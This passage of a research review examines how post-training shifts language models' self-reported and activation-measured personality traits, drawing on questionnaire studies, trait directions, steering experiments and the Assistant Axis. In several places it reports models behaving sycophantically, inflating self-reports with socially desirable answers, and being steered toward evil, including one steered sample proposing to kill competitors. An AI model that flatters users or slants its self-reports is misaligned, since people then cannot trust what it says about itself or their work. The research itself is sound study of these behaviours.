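Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, used a different system, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, to compare 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Extraversion rose in eight pairs, "sensing" (a preference for concrete facts over ideas) in nine, and "judging" (a preference for plans over spontaneity) in eight. In people, sensing goes with low openness, so that result agrees with TRAIT, but the rise in extraversion contradicts it. The study provides little evidence on the agreeable,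 calm profile, because the Myers-Briggs test has no neuroticism scale and the scale nearest to agreeableness, thinking–feeling, showed no general trend. The test was also noisy. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the agreement between two runs of the same model, corrected for chance, was always below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they averaged 30 runs per model.

Instruction-trained models have not always scored high on emotional stability. *RealBehavior* (2023) reports results from two long Big Five questionnaires given to three successive OpenAI models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. Text-davinci-003 scored almost perfectly on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but comparatively low on extraversion and emotional stability, which had risen only slowly from one model to the next. All three models had already had some instruction training, so these results don't compare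 base models with instruct models.

Higher agreeableness after post-training is the most consistent finding. Lower neuroticism appears on two quite different Big Five tests, though individual models can depart from either trend. Results for openness and extraversion seem to depend on the test.

### Can a base model answer a questionnaire?

In the *RealBehavior* experiments, the two earlier models scored lower mainly because they chose the neutral option, and rarely because they chose disagreeable or disorganised answers. The same problem is more serious in base models. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) notes that a model that always answers 3 averages 3 on every trait without having any clear tendency.

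A model that picks numbers at random will also average about 3. Suppose a base model does this and scores 3.0 on both agreeableness and neuroticism, while its instruct version understands the task and scores 4.2 and 1.8. The only certain change would be that the model had started to respond to the items. The base model's random scores would not describe a moderately kind and moderately anxious character, so the comparison could not show that post-training had made the model kinder and calmer. The fall in variability might also occur because the model had started to respond to the items.

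Even post-trained models handle these questionnaires badly. Lee and colleagues gave the BFI to eight of them. The models refused 54% of the items when they could answer freely and 31% when they had to choose an option. Reversing the order of the options changed 62% of the answers. With TRAIT, refusals fell to 3% and zero respectively, but reversing the options still changed about a third of the answers. Some items also make little sense for a program. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that descriptions taken from such tests can involve things language models don't do, such as attending parties.

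Base models could not reliably write a rating. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) partly solved this problem in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* by measuring the probability that each model assigned to each numbered option as the next token. They averaged over both orders of the options and gave base and instruct models identical plain prompts with no chat markers. In all four pairs they tested, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, the instruct version scored higher on agreeableness. The increases ranged from 0.24 to 0.90 points on the five-point scale and averaged 0.56.

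This is probably the best estimate of how far post-training moves self-reported agreeableness, because both versions took the same test and the result is in questionnaire points rather than log-odds. It also shows that the rise does not depend on base models failing to write a valid number. However, a base model that spreads its probability evenly over the five options would still score near 3, so part of the increase could come from answers becoming more definite.

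### Giving the attractive answer

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make a good impression, which psychologists call social desirability bias. This bias would produce a kind, curious and calm profile. Han and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found a similar bias in language models' survey answers.

To give the attractive answer, a model needs to recognise what an item is about. Song and colleagues tested this recognition by showing each model an item and the definition of a trait, then asking whether the item measured that trait. The models' average score was 0.83 for the BFI, where 1 means perfect recognition, but only 0.09 for a set of realistic user questions with possible replies, even though human ratings had linked those replies to particular traits and values.

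Song and colleagues then rewrote the BFI items to hide what they measured. For example, "Has a forgiving nature" became "meets a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly". If a model has a stable level of each trait, its answers to items for the same trait should still be similar. But on average, the traits explained 49% of the variation in item scores before the rewrite and only 24% after, and the share fell in all eight models. About half of the apparent consistency therefore depended on obvious wording. This doesn't prove that the models were inflating their agreeableness, since a model could also answer plainly worded items more consistently because it understands them better.

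Running the same experiment on base and instruct versions would show whether post-training makes models more responsive to such wording. It apparently does for a questionnaire about values such as benevolence and power. With the original items, the values explained 42% of the variation in the base models and 61% in the instruct models, while with the rewritten items they explained 45% in both. However, this comparison covered only four pairs of models, and the BFI showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The claim that post-training teaches models to recognise the item and give the attractive answer is plausible for the Big Five, but the direct evidence so far concerns values.

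### Do the reports match what models do?

If a model's self-reports describe a general disposition, they should help predict its behaviour. Han and colleagues tested this with 12 instruct models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the risk-taking test, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, after being told that a bad card would end the game and cost points. In the sycophancy test, it answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answered again after the user argued for the opposite choice. The other tests measured stereotyped word associations, overconfidence, and whether the model gave the same confidence rating twice.

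Han and colleagues used studies of people to predict the direction of the association for most combinations of trait and task. Only about 24% of the associations in the models were significant, and 52% of these matched the human direction, about what chance would give. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, but higher self-reported agreeableness went with more sycophancy only in the six larger models, and with less in the six smaller ones.

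Han and colleagues found a similar result when they prompted the models to be agreeable. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply under all three styles of prompt, but their sycophancy hardly changed, and the effect was mostly not significant.

This result supports only cautious conclusions. A low success rate was to be expected, because even in people, broad traits only weakly predict single choices in a laboratory. The tasks also required a number, a word or a yes or no, whereas agreeableness might show mainly in the tone of a longer reply. The largest models did better. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of the associations ran in the same direction as in people, significantly more than chance, so the gap may be smaller in today's more capable models. All 12 models had been post-trained, so the experiment cannot show whether the change in self-reports between base and instruct models comes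 with a change in behaviour.

Song and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. They used Value Portrait, which contains 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. A reply counts as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues computed the probability each model assigned to each reply, which measures what the model would tend to write without asking it about itself.

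They tracked agreeableness and two related values, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), in the four pairs, for a total of 12 comparisons. After post-training, the questionnaire scores rose in 11 of the 12, while the scores from the replies rose in seven and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Post-training had clearly affected the replies, because the values that rose or fell were similar across pairs, but they did not match those that rose or fell in the questionnaires.

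Value Portrait is also an imperfect measure of behaviour. The most agreeable reply a model would write itself may differ from all five it is given, and the evidence linking replies to traits consists of fairly modest correlations in people. Still, the result shows that a half-point rise in self-reported agreeableness does not necessarily mean that a model's ordinary replies have become more agreeable.

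Some evidence also suggests that questionnaires measure more than how a model answers questionnaires. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on dialogues written to show high or low levels of each Big Five trait. This changed the models' scores on two personality tests more than prompting did, although the dialogues contained no questionnaire items. Training on conversational style can evidently affect self-reports, but it remains uncertain how far one can infer changed conversation from a changed self-report.

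### What activations could add

Measuring activations along trait directions avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can take the measurement while a base model processes or continues ordinary text, which doesn't require it to use a rating scale. They can also take it while an instruct model corrects a spreadsheet or explains a recipe, when nothing in the prompt suggests a personality test. The resulting projections also aren't capped at 5, as questionnaire scores are.

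Trait directions can still have the same problems as questionnaires. Frising and Balcells, for example, based their directions on questionnaire answers that Llama gave in character. If those answers exaggerate how consistently pleasant an agreeable person is, the direction may partly measure pleasantness in general. A high projection would then be no better evidence of agreeableness than a high BFI score.

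A useful test would measure the same base and instruct models along a fixed agreeableness direction, both while they answer the BFI and while they do everyday tasks. If the instruct model is further towards the agreeable end only during the BFI, post-training has mainly changed how it answers questions about itself. If the difference also appears during everyday tasks, and human readers find the instruct model's replies more agreeable, the questionnaire results reflect a real change in its default character.

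## Where does the assistant's default output fall among trait directions?

Researchers have measured where the default output of several instruct models falls among trait directions, but have not measured the base models' default output in the same way. The results therefore don't show whether post-training moved the models to those positions. If an instruct model's default output is highly agreeable, for example, post-training may have made it so, or the base model's ordinary text may already have been just as agreeable.

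### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues mapped the characters that the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. With Claude Sonnet 4's help, they listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A diplomatic character would answer this differently from an acerbic one.

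A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, then sorted the responses into those that fully played the role, those that showed some of it while still identifying as an AI, and those that did not play it at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens in each remaining group with at least ten responses, so a single role could produce two vectors. This gave 377 vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen. To capture the default, they had the models answer the same questions both with no system prompt and with four neutral ones, such as "Respond as yourself".

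They used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the characters differ. The first component is the direction along which the role vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In ordinary chat responses, however, the components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording of the responses.

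The first component was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and sea monsters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. To find the default's place on each component, Lu and colleagues compared its projection p with the lowest and highest projections among the roles:

r = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

The distance to the nearer extreme is the smaller of r and 1 − r, so it is at most 0.5. On the first component it was 0.03, which puts the default very close to the end where the evaluators and consultants are. On the rest of the top ten components it was between 0.27 and 0.50.

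The default was therefore extreme on the first component and fairly ordinary on the others. Qwen's third component, which is relevant to agreeableness, runs from caregivers, counsellors and healers to hackers, spies and saboteurs. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe it as empathetic versus blunt. They report intermediate positions for the assistant on every component after the first, so Qwen's assistant is apparently much less empathetic than the most empathetic characters it can play.

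### The Assistant Axis

Because the first component seemed to measure how much a character resembles the assistant, Lu and colleagues also built a direction for this resemblance. At each layer, they took the average default activation d and subtracted m, the average of the fully played roles:

A = d − m

This direction, called the Assistant Axis, had a cosine similarity with the first component above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. The paper recommends using the axis for other models because their first component might measure something else.

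The default necessarily scores higher on this axis than the average role does, because their projections differ by (d − m) · A = ‖A‖², which is positive. If the axis were built with the average pirate response in place of d, the pirate would also score at the high end. The first component is better evidence that the default is unusual, because it comes from the role vectors alone. However, some of those vectors come from responses in which the model still identified as an AI, which may have helped make resemblance to the assistant the main difference among them.

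Lu and colleagues also report a figure that is hard to reconcile with a default near the edge. They pooled 912,000 responses that the models gave as default assistants and as other characters, and found that the average default response was at about the 25th percentile of projections on the Assistant Axis. If the percentiles count upwards as usual, roughly three quarters of the responses were more assistant-like than the average default response. This could happen if many of the prompts asked for assistant-like behaviour, but Lu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

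### The nearest traits

The map of roles does not contain trait directions, so Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits, such as "calm", "dramatic" and "acerbic". They built the trait vectors from contrasting instructions in the usual way, then ranked the traits by the cosine similarity between each vector and the default activation. These are the top and bottom five for each model:

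| Model | Nearest to the default | Farthest from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

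The three assistants differ noticeably. Gemma's comes across as composed and systematic, Qwen's as a thoughtful teacher, and Llama's as warm and tactful.

Any translation into Big Five terms is approximate, because Lu and colleagues did not extract five factors. Llama's list suggests high agreeableness most clearly, with four of its five nearest traits describing considerate behaviour. Qwen's list includes "generous", while Gemma's suggests agreeableness only through its distance from "petty". Conscientiousness is prominent in Gemma and Qwen. Only Gemma's "calm" directly describes low neuroticism, and none of the farthest traits clearly means anxious or sad. "Edgy" can mean nervous, but next to "irreverent" and "sarcastic" it more likely means provocative. Qwen's default is also far from "nonchalant", which counts slightly against calmness because a nonchalant person is seldom anxious. However,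 a trait can be close to the default without being among the nearest five of 240.

The principal components of the trait vectors give more support for emotional stability. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component runs from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious to traits such as mercurial and edgy. In Llama, it runs from diplomatic, supportive and conscientious to flippant, petty and bitter. Lu and colleagues associate the first end of each component with the assistant, although the figures of 0.03 and 0.27 to 0.50 apply only to the components found from roles. The trait components also combine several of the Big Five, so this component alone cannot show whether a model that moved towards the composed end had become less neurotic, more conscientious or both. The choice of traits also matters, because a list with many words for composure would tend to produce a component about composure.

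The ranking also depends on what the default is compared with. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen's trait vectors with its Assistant Axis, which measures the default against the average role. They found "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" towards the assistant's end and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" towards the other. These traits concern plain speaking more than kindness. Clarity may be the main difference between an assistant and roles such as a ghost or a prophet, even if kindness is the main difference between it and a rude assistant.

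### Positions on the Big Five directions

The neutral interpolation of Ma and colleagues avoids this translation because it uses a separate direction for each of the Big Five. They applied it to the instruct versions of three smaller models and also had GPT-4.1 mini grade each model's answers to open-ended questions. In the table, the first number comes from the activations and the second from the graded text, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

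| Trait | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 83.6 / 82.5 | 94.1 / 96.2 | 90.3 / 75.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.6 / 90.5 | 86.6 / 97.7 | 90.8 / 92.4 |
| Extraversion | 42.9 / 58.8 | 51.0 / 39.3 | 60.2 / 37.0 |
| Agreeableness | 93.4 / 93.3 | 95.8 / 95.3 | 93.4 / 96.5 |
| Neuroticism | 36.5 / 28.8 | 32.1 / 12.1 | 35.2 / 15.2 |

Direct evidence on Big Five directions comes from three instruct models, all of which are highly agreeable by default. Their agreeableness scores from activations and from text differ by about three points at most. Neuroticism is below the midpoint in every model, but the scores from activations are 8 to 20 points higher than those from text.

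These scores depend on the grades the judge gave to each model's deliberately extreme answers. Suppose those grades were 5 and 95 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. Qwen's agreeableness score of 93.4 would then put its default 98% of the way from its disagreeable answers to its agreeable ones. Its neuroticism score of 36.5 would put it 35% of the way from its calm answers to its neurotic ones.

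It isn't clear whether the text or the activations give the better estimate of neuroticism. A default answer with many warnings might resemble anxious text in some respects without sounding anxious to a judge. The two estimates could also differ because the neutral answers lie off the line between the two extremes. By both measures, these models are much closer to the agreeable end of the agreeableness scale than to the neurotic end of the neuroticism scale.

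### Which traits appear without steering?

Steering may affect traits that a model shows by default differently from traits that it doesn't. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used this difference to classify 53 traits in two instruct models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits include the Big Five, 14 other general traits, and traits relevant to therapy, primary teaching and work as an AI agent. For each trait, they built a direction from contrasting answers and added it during generation at several layers and strengths. gpt-oss-20b graded all the resulting text, including its own, from 0 to 100.

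Let B be a trait's average score without steering, and let Δ be the average gain across the tested layers at the strongest push. Zeng and colleagues define three labels:

- **Natural:** B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, so the model already shows the trait and steering adds little.
- **Steerable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10.
- **Intractable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the method cannot produce a usable direction.

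B is a rating of text, so as evidence about the default these labels are behavioural. The trait directions matter only for Δ.

Zeng and colleagues do not list the labels or baseline scores of the Big Five traits, and their plot of every trait shows only scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-8B, though, the labels are fairly clear from the appendix. Only three of the 19 general traits were natural in this model. Zeng and colleagues name loquaciousness as a natural default, and describe agreeableness with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness with loquaciousness, as pairs anchored by natural traits. The other two natural traits are therefore probably agreeableness and conscientiousness. Openness, extraversion and neuroticism would then be steerable, since none of the general traits was intractable in Qwen3-8B. Neuroticism is also mentioned in the appendix as a trait with a large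 gain under steering.

These labels are consistent with an agreeable assistant. They are also consistent with low neuroticism, but are only weak evidence for it, because a model with a neuroticism baseline of 65 would get the same "steerable" label as one with a baseline of 5.

The labels of the individual Big Five traits are unknown for gpt-oss-20b. Seven of its general traits were natural, seven steerable and four intractable, while Zeng and colleagues treat a fifth, "evil", separately. They report that some personality directions that worked well in Qwen3-8B had little effect in gpt-oss-20b, but don't say which. An intractable label for neuroticism would suggest a calm default that is hard to change, while a natural label would contradict the usual description of assistants.

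Some of the more specialised traits are close to agreeableness and emotional stability. Empathy and "emotional containment" (staying steady when a user is panicking or grieving) were natural in both models. Patience, gentleness and peacekeeping with children were too. This may be partly because the questions invited such answers. For example, one child asks whether 30 is bigger than 13, which is unlikely to prompt an impatient reply.

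The therapy results also resemble professional preferences. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results judged seven of the 17 clinical traits desirable. Six of these were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that defaults follow the norms developers trained the models towards. This is plausible, but the match with one psychologist's judgments shows only that the defaults are desirable, not how they came about.

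The labels are best read as rough groupings. Changing the cut-off for Δ from 10 to 5 or 15 would relabel up to ten traits per model. The written definitions also don't cover traits with a baseline above 70 and a gain above 10. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b, for example, has a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, and Zeng and colleagues count it as steerable.

### Is there a ceiling on agreeableness and calm?

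If a model is already very agreeable, steering it further in that direction may have little visible effect. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, call this a ceiling effect and attribute it to training that has already made the model dependable and calm. They worked with the instruct version of Qwen 2.5 7B and built a separate direction for each end of each Big Five trait, so that "calm" and "nervous" had their own vectors. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers for the trait in question. The table gives the average scores for three of the five traits at four steering strengths, where 0 is the default:

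| Direction | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Calm (low neuroticism) | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |

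The column for 0 also describes the default's behaviour in Big Five terms. The assistant is very compassionate and very calm, while its scores on the other two traits are less extreme, at 63.3 for "inventive" and 45.4 for "outgoing".

The ceiling claim holds for "calm" and "dependable", whose scores stayed within a point of the default however strongly the researchers steered upwards. It holds less well for "compassionate", whose score rose by 5.1 points at a steering strength of +1, more than half of the 9.2 points between the default and a perfect score.

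Steering in the opposite direction shows that ineffective vectors don't explain the flat scores. At −1, "calm" fell by 41.3 points, "dependable" by 24.6 and "compassionate" by 19.0. The scores stay flat because the grading scale has no room left at the top, or perhaps because the judge can't tell a calm answer from an even calmer one. The model's activations might still move further along the direction while the grade stays at 96, so a flat score doesn't prove that the default has reached the end of the direction.

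These grades probably don't depend much on the choice of judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced nearly the same scores for all ten directions. On a sample of 200 answers, the average ratings of three human experts correlated with GPT-4.1 mini's at 0.91.

The ceiling doesn't explain another result that Feng and colleagues attribute to it. On a separate benchmark with a scale from 1 to 5, they steered Llama 3 8B towards each of the ten trait ends, and "dependable" got the lowest final score, 4.46, compared with 4.80 for "careless". They argue that the model was already so dependable that steering had little to add. But a ceiling limits how much a score can rise, and can't explain why the final score for dependability was lower than the one for carelessness.

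Traits with low default scores differ in how easily they can be increased. A push of +1 raised "careless" by 81.0 points but "self-interested" by only 4.9, though both started below 10. Feng and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model harder to steer toward self-interest. On the other benchmark, however, they steered Llama 3 8B to 4.75 out of 5 for "antagonistic", their term there for low agreeableness. The difficulty may be specific to Qwen, or it may depend on how each test defines a disagreeable answer.

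The *PERSONA* scores also show how much labels like "natural" and "intractable" depend on the test. Under the cut-offs of Zeng and colleagues, "self-interested" would be intractable if the test stopped at a strength of +1, where the score rises by 4.9 points, but steerable at +2, where it rises by 13.1. The label can also depend on the choice of layers. When Feng and colleagues applied the "nervous" vector at five layers with a strength of +1, the score rose by 32.5 points at layer 20 and by between 1 and 8 points at the other four. The average gain is 10.5 points, barely enough for the "steerable" label, even though steering at layer 20 gives substantial control over how nervous the model sounds.

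## Were the trait directions there before post-training?

Post-training may give a model its trait directions, or it may only change how the model uses directions it already had. For the Big Five, the most direct evidence comes from Ju and colleagues and from Hsu and colleagues. Both groups recovered information about these traits from base models' activations, in most cases about as well as from instruct models' activations. Neither group tracked a direction through training or tested whether a base model's direction still works in the finished assistant. The experiments that did so concern other traits, the Assistant Axis or emotions.

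### Four traits during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined 17 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest had processed 4.2 billion tokens and the last 6.1 trillion. At each checkpoint they tried to build directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from the model's continuations about Alex, and then steered the same checkpoint with them. They measured the result as

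Δ = average trait score with steering − average trait score without steering,

where GPT-4.1 mini graded the text from 0 to 100.

Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model either wrote incoherent text or failed to express the trait, so the researchers had no suitable answers to average. The directions may have formed earlier. At 21 billion tokens, the model continued "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil direction added, it wrote that he could get rid of them only by killing them.

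The trait directions developed at different speeds. The evil direction had nearly its full effect almost as soon as the researchers could build it, whereas the humour direction barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common and simple in web text, while humour needs a subtler command of language. How often a checkpoint expressed a trait on request did not predict how well that trait's direction steered it.

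The early date also means that the directions cannot have come from the assistant-like text in OLMo 3's midtraining data.

The directions kept changing after they appeared. At the earliest usable checkpoint, their cosine similarity to the directions from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, and it then rose steadily. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so 0.3 is far more than chance. Still, only about 9% (0.3²) of the early direction's squared length lies along the final one.

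The text used to derive the directions also changed during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations by motive and found that sadism (harm for pleasure) became more common. Sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid a problematic view by being indirect. The directions for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel, which suggests the model may represent the two traits partly together. If so, a direction for low agreeableness might also mix rudeness with a wish to do harm.

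### Steering the finished assistant

To test whether post-training replaced these directions with new ones, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the directions from the pretraining checkpoints to steer OLMo after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Directions from the base checkpoints still increased the traits in the final model, which suggests that post-training had not replaced them. Directions from later checkpoints generally had larger effects.

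This is good evidence that post-training did not erase the directions. It doesn't show how far post-training rotated them, because the published cosine similarities only compare pretraining checkpoints with one another. The directions could have changed somewhat and still worked for steering, since those from early pretraining worked despite their low similarity to the later ones.

The effect of steering also changed between the stages of post-training. In one experiment, the researchers steered each version with a new direction built from that version. After SFT, Δ fell only for impoliteness and rose for the other three traits. Δ for evil and sycophancy fell only after DPO. The researchers attribute the fall for impoliteness to the polite example answers in SFT, and the later falls to DPO's preference data, which penalises harmful content. When they steered all the versions with directions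 from the base model, most of the reduction again came at DPO, and the final reinforcement learning added little.

They suspect that the rise in evil after SFT appears only because a clean direction is easier to extract from an instruct model. That could explain the first experiment, but not a rise measured with the base model's direction, because nothing is then extracted from the SFT model. Another possible explanation is the change in test format, since the base model continued sentences about Alex while the post-trained models answered in their chat format.

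### What "suppression" means here

A fall in Δ, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues call "suppression" of the trait, can happen without any change in the model's default, because Δ measures how much steering changes the text. In a hypothetical example, an SFT model scores 2 out of 100 for evil by default and 42 with steering, so Δ = 40. After DPO it still scores 2 by default but only 12 with steering, so Δ = 10. DPO has made the model harder to steer towards evil without making its ordinary answers any less evil.

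Conversely, the default can shift while Δ stays the same. If the default score for sycophancy falls from 50 to 30 and the steered score falls from 80 to 60, the model has become much less sycophantic, but Δ is still 30. Finding out which stage moved the default requires the unsteered scores or the projections of unsteered answers.

The TRAIT results of Lee and colleagues suggest that defaults and steerability can change at different stages. In their Llama 2 model, agreeableness and neuroticism changed sharply at SFT and hardly at all at DPO. They tested behaviour in a different model, so their results don't contradict the OLMo result, but they do make it weak evidence that preference training makes assistants agreeable. Impoliteness, the OLMo trait closest to low agreeableness, had already become harder to induce after SFT.

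None of the four traits is a Big Five factor, and an evil character can be calm, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about when a direction for emotional stability forms.

### The same experiment on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and a different tokenizer. They used 15 checkpoints, the earliest at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. The directions already worked at that checkpoint, which agrees with the OLMo result, but it comes too late in training to confirm the 0.22% figure. The directions also changed less over the rest of training than they did in OLMo, probably because the first Apertus checkpoint came later.

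Early directions for impoliteness and sycophancy still mostly worked on Apertus's instruct version, but evil directions from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect. The researchers steered Apertus's instruct version toward evil less strongly than OLMo's (0.3 against 0.55 of the typical activation length), but this can't be the whole explanation, because later evil directions did work on Apertus at 0.3. So an evil direction could steer the early base model without steering the assistant.

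Apertus's instruct version otherwise showed less suppression than OLMo's. Humour was also easier to induce in Apertus than in OLMo, even though the Apertus checkpoints were seldom funny when asked to be. The researchers tested only one post-trained version of Apertus, so the finding that suppression happens mainly at DPO is based only on OLMo.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues also looked for the structure around the assistant in base models. They ran the answers of Gemma 2 27B's instruct version through the base model and used the base model's activations to recompute the main components of variation among the roles. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct version. In both versions, the first component had bohemians and bards at one end and engineers at the other.

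The vectors for individual roles matched even more closely, with similarities above 0.99. However, these vectors probably include the large common component of the model's activations, which would raise their similarity. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role before computing the components, so the lower similarities between components are more informative.

When the base model processed the default assistant's answers, its activations were again near one end of the first component. The assistant's text therefore produces an assistant-like activation even with the base weights. Some of the agreement must come from the text, because a bard's answers contain different words from an engineer's and any competent language model would represent that difference.

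Steering gives evidence that depends less on shared text. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the corresponding base models with it. The base models then completed short openings about the speaker's job and traits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the completions and sorted them into categories, counting only the first three traits when a completion listed several.

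When steered towards the assistant, both base models more often described supportive professional work, such as therapy or consulting, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose. Both also used more words for agreeableness, such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Gemma used fewer words for extraversion ("energetic", "outgoing") and neuroticism ("anxious", "impatient", "stubborn"), while Llama used fewer for openness ("creative", "curious").

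This is the closest the Assistant Axis experiments come to measuring Big Five traits. The evidence is behavioural, because it consists of words in the models' self-descriptions, but Lu and colleagues produced those words by changing the activations. It suggests that base models already associate the direction towards the assistant with agreeable people. The evidence for a link with calmness is weaker, because they report the fall in neuroticism only for Gemma, and two of their three example words, "impatient" and "stubborn", could just as well describe a disagreeable person.

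All four shifts have the same sign as the changes from base model to SFT on TRAIT, where agreeableness rose and the other three traits fell. This may be a coincidence, because each of the three decreases under steering appeared in only one of the two models. If it isn't, some of the changes in a model's profile may result from making it act like a helpful professional, without any training aimed at each trait separately.

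Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits helpful human characters from the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. The axis may instead partly promote a type of writing, such as professional prose. People who write "I would describe myself as" in a job application usually go on to call themselves friendly and helpful, so a push towards such prose could produce the same words. Steering with a direction for formal or professional writing would help distinguish the two explanations.

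### Emotions in a base model

A direction for neuroticism would presumably draw on how a model represents fear, distress and calm. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured such representations in base Gemma 2 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 scenarios. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged the base model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

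The resulting vectors differed mainly in valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. This first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and ran from "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" to "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened". For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this component correlated with pleasantness ratings at 0.72. The second component resembled arousal, or how activated an emotion is, and correlated with human ratings at 0.67. But this result appeared only with the full set of 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

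Base Gemma distinguished pleasant from unpleasant emotions before any assistant training. But its main emotional axis runs from terror to kindness, which combines something like agreeableness with something like emotional stability. If post-training moved a model toward the kindness end of such an axis, the model could seem to become both kinder and calmer even if training rewarded only one of those changes. This is speculative, because the vectors describe momentary emotions in stories rather than lasting traits, and Hollowell did not test an assistant.

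Part of the structure comes from vocabulary. The correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was already 0.48 in the model's static token embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the first layer. The rest of the alignment depended on context. The role of vocabulary also makes it less surprising that the OLMo directions appeared early, since a direction for evil could start as little more than a contrast between violent and harmless words.

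Claude, an instruct model, wrote all the stories, so the results describe how a base model processes an assistant's version of emotion. Hollowell also tested the vectors on the 723 documents from public collections that activated them most strongly. Emotions with similar vectors tended to be active at the same tokens in these documents too, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of similarity. The structure is evidently not limited to Claude's stories, although documents chosen for strong activation aren't typical text.

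### Personalities in the weights

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personalities in a model's weights instead of its activations. They ran a model on a small set of examples of a character and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the average size of the activation it received. They then set the low-scoring weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. The resulting smaller network expressed the character more strongly. A "contrastive" version kept the weights that best separated a character from its opposite.

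Most of Ye and colleagues' personality tests use Myers-Briggs types, and their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models covers only wealth-seeking. For Llama 2 13B, the four variants of the method scored between 54.5% and 66.0% on the base model and between 59.0% and 70.5% on the instruction-tuned one. They conclude that instruction tuning mostly makes the surface output more stable and leaves the underlying pathways intact.

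The results don't establish this, because they show only that the method works about equally well on both versions, not that it kept the same weights in each. Measuring the overlap between the two sets of weights would have tested the claim directly. The instruction-tuned model's advantage of 0.5 to 5 points may also be noise. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test with 200 questions, and each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Finally, choosing which weights to keep also fits the model to the examples, so a successful subnetwork may not have existed as a distinct unit beforehand.

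### Many directions can steer the same trait

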